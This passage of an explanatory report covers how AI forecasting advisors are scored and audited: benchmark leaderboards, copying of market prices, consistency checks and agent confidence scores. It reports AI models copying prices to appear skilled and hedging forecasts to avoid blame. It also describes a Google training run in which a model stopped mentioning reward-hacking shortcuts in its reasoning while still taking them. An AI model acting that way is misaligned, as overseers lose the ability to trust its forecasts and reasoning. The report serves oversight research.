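where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Always saying 50% scores about 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's own Brier score on the questions an entrant answered, then adds back the market's average over all questions. An entrant therefore rises above the market only by being more accurate than it.

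Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model in October 2025, GPT-4.5, still trailed superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had closed by July 2026. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models.

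### Why copying the market is safe

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used 423,396 resolved forecasts to work out the score an entrant would get on market questions by submitting the price it saw. The table compares that score with the standings of 11 August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
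| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

When the institute's test models were not shown the price, they did barely better than answering 50% to every question. Seeing the price made them look far more skilful, but they would have done better still by copying it unchanged.

Dominus found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market and that none did demonstrably better. The calculation used the market price on the due date, although the analysis describes it as the price entrants were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so an entrant that copied the price it saw would tend to score slightly worse than the market. A direct comparison with the price shown gives a similar but less dramatic result: 204 of the 273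 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than copying it.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the market, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. In a field this large, about two entrants would be significantly ahead by luck alone. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was already leading on much of the same data.

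Copying the market price is attractive because it limits the damage from poor judgement. Suppose the price is 30% and a model estimates 50% from its own research. If the market is right, reporting 50% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, while copying doesn't worsen it at all. If the true probability is 40%, copying worsens the score by only 0.01. A copier also shares its mistakes with others, which protects its reputation in the models of herding described earlier.

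An advisor that repeats the market price may be honest. If it has no reason to think it knows better than the market, the price is its real belief, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting that belief. But an overseer who can already see the price learns nothing from the copy. Most manufacturers can't look up a market price for a supplier's failure, so an advisor's good record on market questions may be weak evidence of how good its advice to them would be.

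Some models clearly copy market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. GPT-4.5 led the other models in October 2025.

The evidence that other entrants copied market prices is less clear. One anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard came within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions. But Dominus points out that a close match doesn't prove copying. About half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

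### Flaws in the leaderboards

A forecaster's Brier Index can change without any new forecasts. The superforecasters made theirs in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. Their index on those questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their lead over the market in Brier points stayed the same, but the formula adds back the average question difficulty, which rose by 37% as other questions resolved. A reader who compared Cassi's 76.6 in August with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would wrongly conclude that Cassi was behind. Dominus recommends publishing the adjusted Brier score and the score for copying alongside the index.

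The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. One way it could fail is that the average entrant does better relative to the market when the market is unsure. Dominus checked this and found that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by 0.0006, far too little to matter.

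Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It has announced a new round for autumn 2026 with superforecasters and questions about quantiles, which ask for a range of possible values. The current test has only yes/no questions, but a manufacturer might need to know how many weeks late a delivery will be.

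The institute also defends its use of the due-date price. It told Dominus that the latest price is a fair standard for entrants on the main leaderboard because they may use search and other tools. A separate leaderboard covers models that didn't receive market prices, but the institute plans to retire it.

ForecastBench avoids the serious flaw of leaked answers, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Many other tests ask a model to forecast events that have already happened and try to hide the news from it. Paleka and colleagues show how easily the answers leak. They restricted a web search to the period before October 2024 and still found a page about that month's Nobel Peace Prize. Search engines also rank old pages using later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous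 only during the pandemic. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus cites such leaks as a reason to distrust claims of parity based on past events.

The *Financial Times* ran a test of this kind on US interest rate decisions, with controls against leaks. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters, who put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The cut came, but one success is weak evidence of better judgement, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier penalty of only 0.0064, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100%.

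### People and AI on the same questions

Metaculus avoids both the old human baseline and the leaks by having professionals and AI systems forecast the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team's average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie, was −20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.94).

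Choosing the right systems still matters. A team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.1 against the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. An overseer can't assume that an ordinary model forecasts as well as the best systems, though *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

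Alexander concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. These give the probability of one event if another happens, and decisions often require them. A manufacturer deciding whether to lend money to a struggling supplier needs to know the supplier's chance of failure with the loan and without it, but only the forecast for the option it chooses can be scored.

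## Checks on a single AI answer before the outcome is known

After a forecast fails, an AI advisor can answer the original question again without knowing the outcome, whereas a human advisor can't forget what happened. The manufacturer whose supplier failed can restore the version of the model it used, supply the files the model had then, and repeat the question as often as it likes. It can also reword the question, change a fact in the files, or try the model on similar suppliers from earlier years. The case review then has a sample of answers to examine instead of a single failed forecast. Many of these tests also work before anyone knows whether a supplier will fail.

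Suppose the advisor overlooked the supplier's unpaid tax bill, which was in its files. If it overlooks the bill in 18 of 20 reruns, it has a steady weakness. If it does so only once, the original failure was probably a slip. Even if it never does, the overseer can't rule out a miss rate of up to 14% for such bills. If instead the bill wasn't in its files, and adding it raises the forecast from 10% to 35%, the advisor lacked information.

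The rerun has to exclude later news, which can enter through a web search or a newer model's training. An overseer therefore needs to save the files and the exact question when asking for the forecast, and make sure the same version of the model will still be available for the rerun.

### From one failure to a pattern

A reviewer who suspects that the advisor ignores unpaid tax bills in general can't test this on the failed case, because that case prompted the suspicion. The reviewer can instead add an unpaid tax bill to the files of 30 other suppliers and compare the forecasts with and without it. This shows whether the advisor takes tax bills into account, but only past outcomes can show how much they should change a forecast.

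A reviewer who tests enough suspicions will confirm some by chance. If an advisor has none of 20 suspected faults and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the reviewer has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* that single examples don't establish a pattern. They had AI models search for patterns in the behaviour of other models and found that 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the search method.

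To reduce false findings, the researchers used half of the questions to find possible patterns and the other half to test them under a stricter statistical standard. This lowered the share of false patterns to about 10%, their target, but they found 36% fewer real patterns with the same total number of questions.

### A bet that exposes inconsistent probabilities

Consistency checks can be done before any outcome is known, because the laws of probability constrain the answers to related questions. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a specific event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

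*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses bets to measure violations of the rules of probability. In one example, a model gave a stock a 40.00% chance of a small fall the next day and a 38.33% chance of a small rise. In a separate session, it gave an 81.67% chance of a small move in either direction, although the two earlier probabilities add up to only 78.33%.

Suppose the model had to trade betting tickets at those prices, with each ticket paying $1 if its outcome occurs. A gambler buys the tickets for a small fall and a small rise for 78.33 cents together, and sells the model a ticket for a small move in either direction for 81.67 cents. If the stock makes a small move, the gambler collects $1 and pays out $1. If it makes a large one, all three tickets are worthless. Either way, the gambler keeps the 3.34-cent difference.

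Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a gambler can construct one exactly when the stated probabilities break the laws of probability. The bets show that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one. The profit also measures how inconsistent the numbers are. It is 1.11 cents per ticket, so the model would have had to change at least one answer by at least 1.11 percentage points to be consistent.

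Checking whether an advisor's probabilities add up to 100% can catch some kinds of hedging. Suppose an advisor moves every forecast halfway to 50%. If its own estimate of a supplier's chance of failing is 10%, it reports 30% for failure and 70% for survival. These add up to 100%, so the check misses the hedging. The check catches it if the overseer asks separately whether the supplier will fail, be taken over or carry on as before. Exactly one of these must happen, but the advisor's three answers add up to 125%.

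An advisor that never goes below 10% for fear of blame is even easier to catch. The overseer can ask for the chance that the supplier will fail in each month of the coming year, using a separate session for each month. If the advisor answers 10% every time, the monthly chances add up to 120%, even though its forecast for the whole year was 10%.

### How consistent the models are

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They asked each model 14 related questions about the next day's return for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The smallest change that would have made the answers consistent averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

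GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly consistent when it received all 14 questions at once. An overseer who wants to know how an advisor behaves with different users should therefore ask each question in a separate session. Irrelevant remarks made the model less consistent, in some cases about ten times less. The most disruptive remarks were that the user felt optimistic and that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". A model that shifted every answer towards 70% would give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

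Asking an AI the same question several times shows whether its answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be inconsistent with its other answers. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging the repeats made its answers only slightly more consistent with each other.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used repeated questions to measure how much inconsistency comes from random variation. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities instead of text, and the open language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 short test cases had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the percentages it wrote and from its internal probability of answering "yes".

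| Model | Average distance of the two answers' total from 100% | "Yes" to both (of 480 pairs) | "No" to both (of 480 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, written percentages | 12.2 points | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, internal probabilities | 29.3 points | 4 | 196 |

Random variation explains only about 1.3 points of Jev's gap. Most of the rest arises because Jev consistently tends to rate single labels too high. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average.

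The excess over 100% looks like hedging towards 50%. Jev rated single labels 4.7 points too high on average, and statements that one of the other two labels applied 4.3 points too low, as such hedging would produce. But when the question was whether a label did *not* apply, its answers were nearly right on average, which hedging wouldn't explain. The wording of the question must matter too, so an overseer shouldn't take an excess over 100% as proof of a motive.

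### Why a consistent advisor may still be useless

An advisor that always states the base rate is perfectly consistent, but its forecasts are uninformative. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a consistent forecaster, one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten checks on models from that year, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. Always answering 50% passes at least three of the ten, including the one on an event and its opposite. But some checks did correlate with accuracy, and the best of these used conditional probabilities. For example, the chance that a bank refuses a loan, multiplied by the chance that the supplier fails if the loan is refused, must equal the chance that both happen. Models that violated this law less tended to have better Brier scores, with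 a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.91, although the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, in which case making a model more consistent wouldn't necessarily improve its forecasts.

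Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to be consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. They warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest drawing the checks at random, or having another AI choose ones that the model is likely to fail.

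Failing a check is therefore stronger evidence against an answer than passing is for it. The checks are most useful where no scored record can exist yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's one-day return two, five or ten years ahead, and the smallest correction rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 points.

### Confidence along an agent's run

An AI agent working on a long task can state after every step how likely it is to succeed. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proposes the Trajectory Proper Score, which scores each stated probability against the final result and takes a weighted average of those scores. If the scoring rule used at each step is strictly proper, so is the whole score. The overseer still has to wait for the task's result, but that usually arrives long before anyone knows whether the resulting advice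 was good.

Suppose two agents each take four steps to look for a supplier's latest accounts, and both fail. One gives its chances of success as 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%, and the other as 60%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The paper's standard weights for four steps are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which favour early steps. Applying these weights to the Brier score at each step gives the overconfident agent 0.54 and the other 0.24. All four estimates share one outcome, so a run doesn't count as four independent forecasts, but the sequence shows when, if at all, each agent began to lower its estimate.

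Raghu and colleagues applied the score to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. On 201 conversational tasks, its stated chance of success was nearly always 90%, 95% or 100%. Its average logarithmic score was 5.66 worse than that of a forecaster who always gave the overall success rate. The penalty for failing after stating 95% is only 3.0, so much of the gap must come from failed tasks where the model had stated 100%. After Platt scaling, its average score was 0.008 better than the constant forecast's, so even the corrected probabilities contained almost no useful information.

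Unfinished runs can also mislead an overseer. In an online shopping test, 163 runs finished and 145 reached the step limit. The researchers excluded another 192 in which the agent's output was malformed. The unfinished runs were about three times as long as the finished ones, which suggests harder tasks, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Scoring only the finished runs would leave out many of the tasks on which the agent should have been less confident.

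The overseer can also test an AI agent by restarting it many times from the same step, which is impossible with a human advisor. The agent's confidence at that step should match the share of restarts that succeed. Outside events, such as a supplier's failure, can't be rerun, but a weaker test works for forecasts of them. An honest forecaster can't expect to revise a forecast in a particular direction, because it would already have included any change it expected. If an advisor's estimates for many unrelated suppliers average 10% at first and 20% at the end, the overseer has reason to distrust one of the two figures before any supplier fails.

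### Reasons recorded in advance

An overseer can also have the advisor record its main reasons, with a probability for each, when it makes the forecast. Suppose the supplier's future depends mainly on a bank loan. The advisor estimates an 80% chance that the bank will renew the loan in March, and a 3% chance that the supplier will fail if the bank renews and 38% if it refuses. The supplier's overall chance of failing is then 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 38% = 10%.

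If the supplier fails in the autumn, the reviewer can look at what the bank did in March. If it refused the loan, the advisor had anticipated this kind of failure and should have raised its forecast to 38% in the spring. If it renewed the loan and the supplier failed over its tax bill, the reviewer knows to check whether the bill was in the files. A sensible list of main reasons omits many unlikely ones, so leaving the bill off doesn't prove the advisor was careless. But the written list makes it harder for a reviewer with hindsight to decide that the danger was obvious all along. The overseer can also score the advisor's forecast about the loan in March.

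The advisor's stated reasons may not be what produced its forecast. To check, the overseer can add a letter to the files confirming that the bank has renewed the loan, then rerun the question. If the forecast stays at 10% instead of falling to about 3%, the loan affected the forecast less than the stated reasons implied.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Judging an advisor by that reasoning is a form of process accountability, which in the forecasting tournament went with more persuasive explanations but less accurate forecasts. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the reasoning that produced its answer, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) suggests.

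Penalties in training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

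An overseer who only counted the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This was one small run, and it concerned shortcuts, not forecasts. But if training penalised the phrase "to hedge", the model that used it when shading its forecast for a swimming record might likewise stop writing the phrase and shade the forecast anyway. An overseer can read the reasoning for clues, but a test that changes the facts and measures the forecast is harder to pass by changing the wording alone.

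### Negligent falsehoods and hedged advice

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a standard that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Negligent falsehoods are easier to judge than lies because nobody has to prove an intention to deceive. They also proposed institutions to evaluate AI systems before and after release.

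A 10% forecast that a supplier will fail isn't false just because the supplier fails. For probabilities, the standard would have to be whether the advisor could feasibly have given a clearly better number. This is mostly speculation with a person, but the overseer can test it with an AI. If the same model, given the same files, gives 35% as soon as someone asks it to look for unpaid taxes, it could have given a different forecast the first time.

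That test can reintroduce hindsight, because the reviewer asks about taxes only after learning that they mattered. Asking may also raise the model's estimate of the risk even when the supplier is sound. A fair version would give the model the same list of ordinary risks for many suppliers, including ones that survived. If the forecasts for sound suppliers also jump to 35%, the question has raised the estimates without helping the model tell sound suppliers from failing ones.

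Inconsistent answers fit the standard more easily. If an advisor gives a 10% chance of failure for the year and 10% for each month, those figures can't all be right, and simple addition would have shown the error. An overseer could call the answer negligent without waiting for an outcome.

The standard is weakest against hedging. For questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggested treating overconfident statements as negligent while allowing sufficiently unconfident ones. Under that rule, an advisor could always avoid a finding of negligence by expressing more doubt. But needless doubt misleads people. If an advisor with an excellent record says it can't tell whether a supplier will survive, the manufacturer may reasonably conclude that the supplier is in trouble and spend $20,000 on a backup it doesn't need.

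A standard for hedged advice would have to cover needless vagueness as well as false confidence. Rerunning a question with changed details can expose an advisor whose doubts disappear when the overseer describes a different judge, or whose disclaimers stay the same whatever the facts. The overseer needs a better-informed rival advisor for comparison to catch one that says 10% for every supplier, whatever it believes and however anyone asks, because reruns can't expose it.
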